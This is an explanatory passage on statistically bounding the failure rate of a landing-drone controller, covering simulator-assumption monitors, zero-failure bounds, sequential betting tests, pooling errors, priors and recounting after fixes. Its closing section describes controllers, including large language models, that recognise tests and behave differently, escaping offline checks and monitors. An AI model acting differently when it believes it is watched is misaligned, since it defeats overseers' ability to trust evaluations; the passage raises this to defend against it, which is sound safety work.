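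The proposal contains no experimental results. A follow-up, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), develops ways to split assumptions into parts that available monitors can check. It also bounds the probability of safety when assumptions fail.

For the landing drone, a monitor can easily check that the wind stays below the simulator's limit of 8 metres per second, but it needs many landings to tell whether strong gusts have become more common. Changes show up sooner in frequent events than in crashes. If 5% of simulated landings drift early but 12 of the first 100 real ones do, the simulator is probably wrong, because a count that high would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the real share were 5%.

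### Updating the bound in service

Landings in service come from the real path measure, so they need no allowance for simulator error. If the operator plans in advance to review the record after 299 landings, and none has failed, the zero-failure rule gives p_real ≤ 1% with 95% confidence. This requires the conditions to stay the same and the landings to be independent. A bound from summer landings may not hold in winter, and landings on the same windy day may not be independent, since the same wind could make several of them fail.

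An operator who checks after every landing needs a confidence sequence or a bet like the one described earlier. Suppose the certified bound is p ≤ 1%, and the operator bets on a failure probability of 5%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 5, and each safe landing multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the operator withdraws the certificate when the stake reaches 20, the chance of ever withdrawing a correct certificate is at most 5%. Three failures within the first 47 landings are enough to reach that threshold.

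After 200 safe landings, though, the stake is so small that it would need at least seven more failures to reach 20. An operator who wants to detect later changes can start a new bet every month and divide δ among the months.

Simulated and real landings shouldn't go into the same count. Suppose 459 simulated landings were all safe, but two of 100 real ones failed. Pooling them gives two failures in 559 and a 95% upper bound of 1.1% on the failure rate. The real landings alone give a bound of 6.2%. The pooled figure would be valid only if the simulator were accurate, which the two failures give reason to doubt.

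An engineer can still use the simulator's result by stating a prior belief. Suppose they are 90% confident that the simulator is right and p is 0.1%, and otherwise expect p to be 5%. One failure in the first 20 landings is about 19 times as likely if p is 5%, so their confidence in the simulator drops from 90% to 32%. If they see 100 safe landings instead, it rises to 99.9%. As in the road-testing example, the engineer needs to justify the 90% separately.

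After a failure, engineers usually change something, and the old count no longer applies directly. A retrained network has its own path measure, so its count starts again from zero. The operator might instead keep the network and ban landings in strong wind because both crashes happened there. Recalculating the bound without the strong-wind landings would be misleading, since the operator chose the rule after seeing which landings failed, so a bound for calmer weather needs new landings.

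### Controllers that recognise tests

Offline guarantees rely on the controller behaving the same way in a test as it would in the same situation in use. A network that can distinguish tests from real use may break this premise, even if nobody designed it to. For example, a drone's network could learn to fly differently when it sees the unnaturally clean images of a simulator. In 2026, system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety, described signs that large language models could recognize tests. If a controller fails in 5% of real runs but never in a test, Δ is at least 5%, and even a million tests will not reveal it. A monitor calibrated on test runs can miss the same failures. Testers can remove the cues they know about, but they can't be sure of finding every cue the network uses. Records from actual use avoid this problem if the controller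 can't tell which runs will count as evidence.
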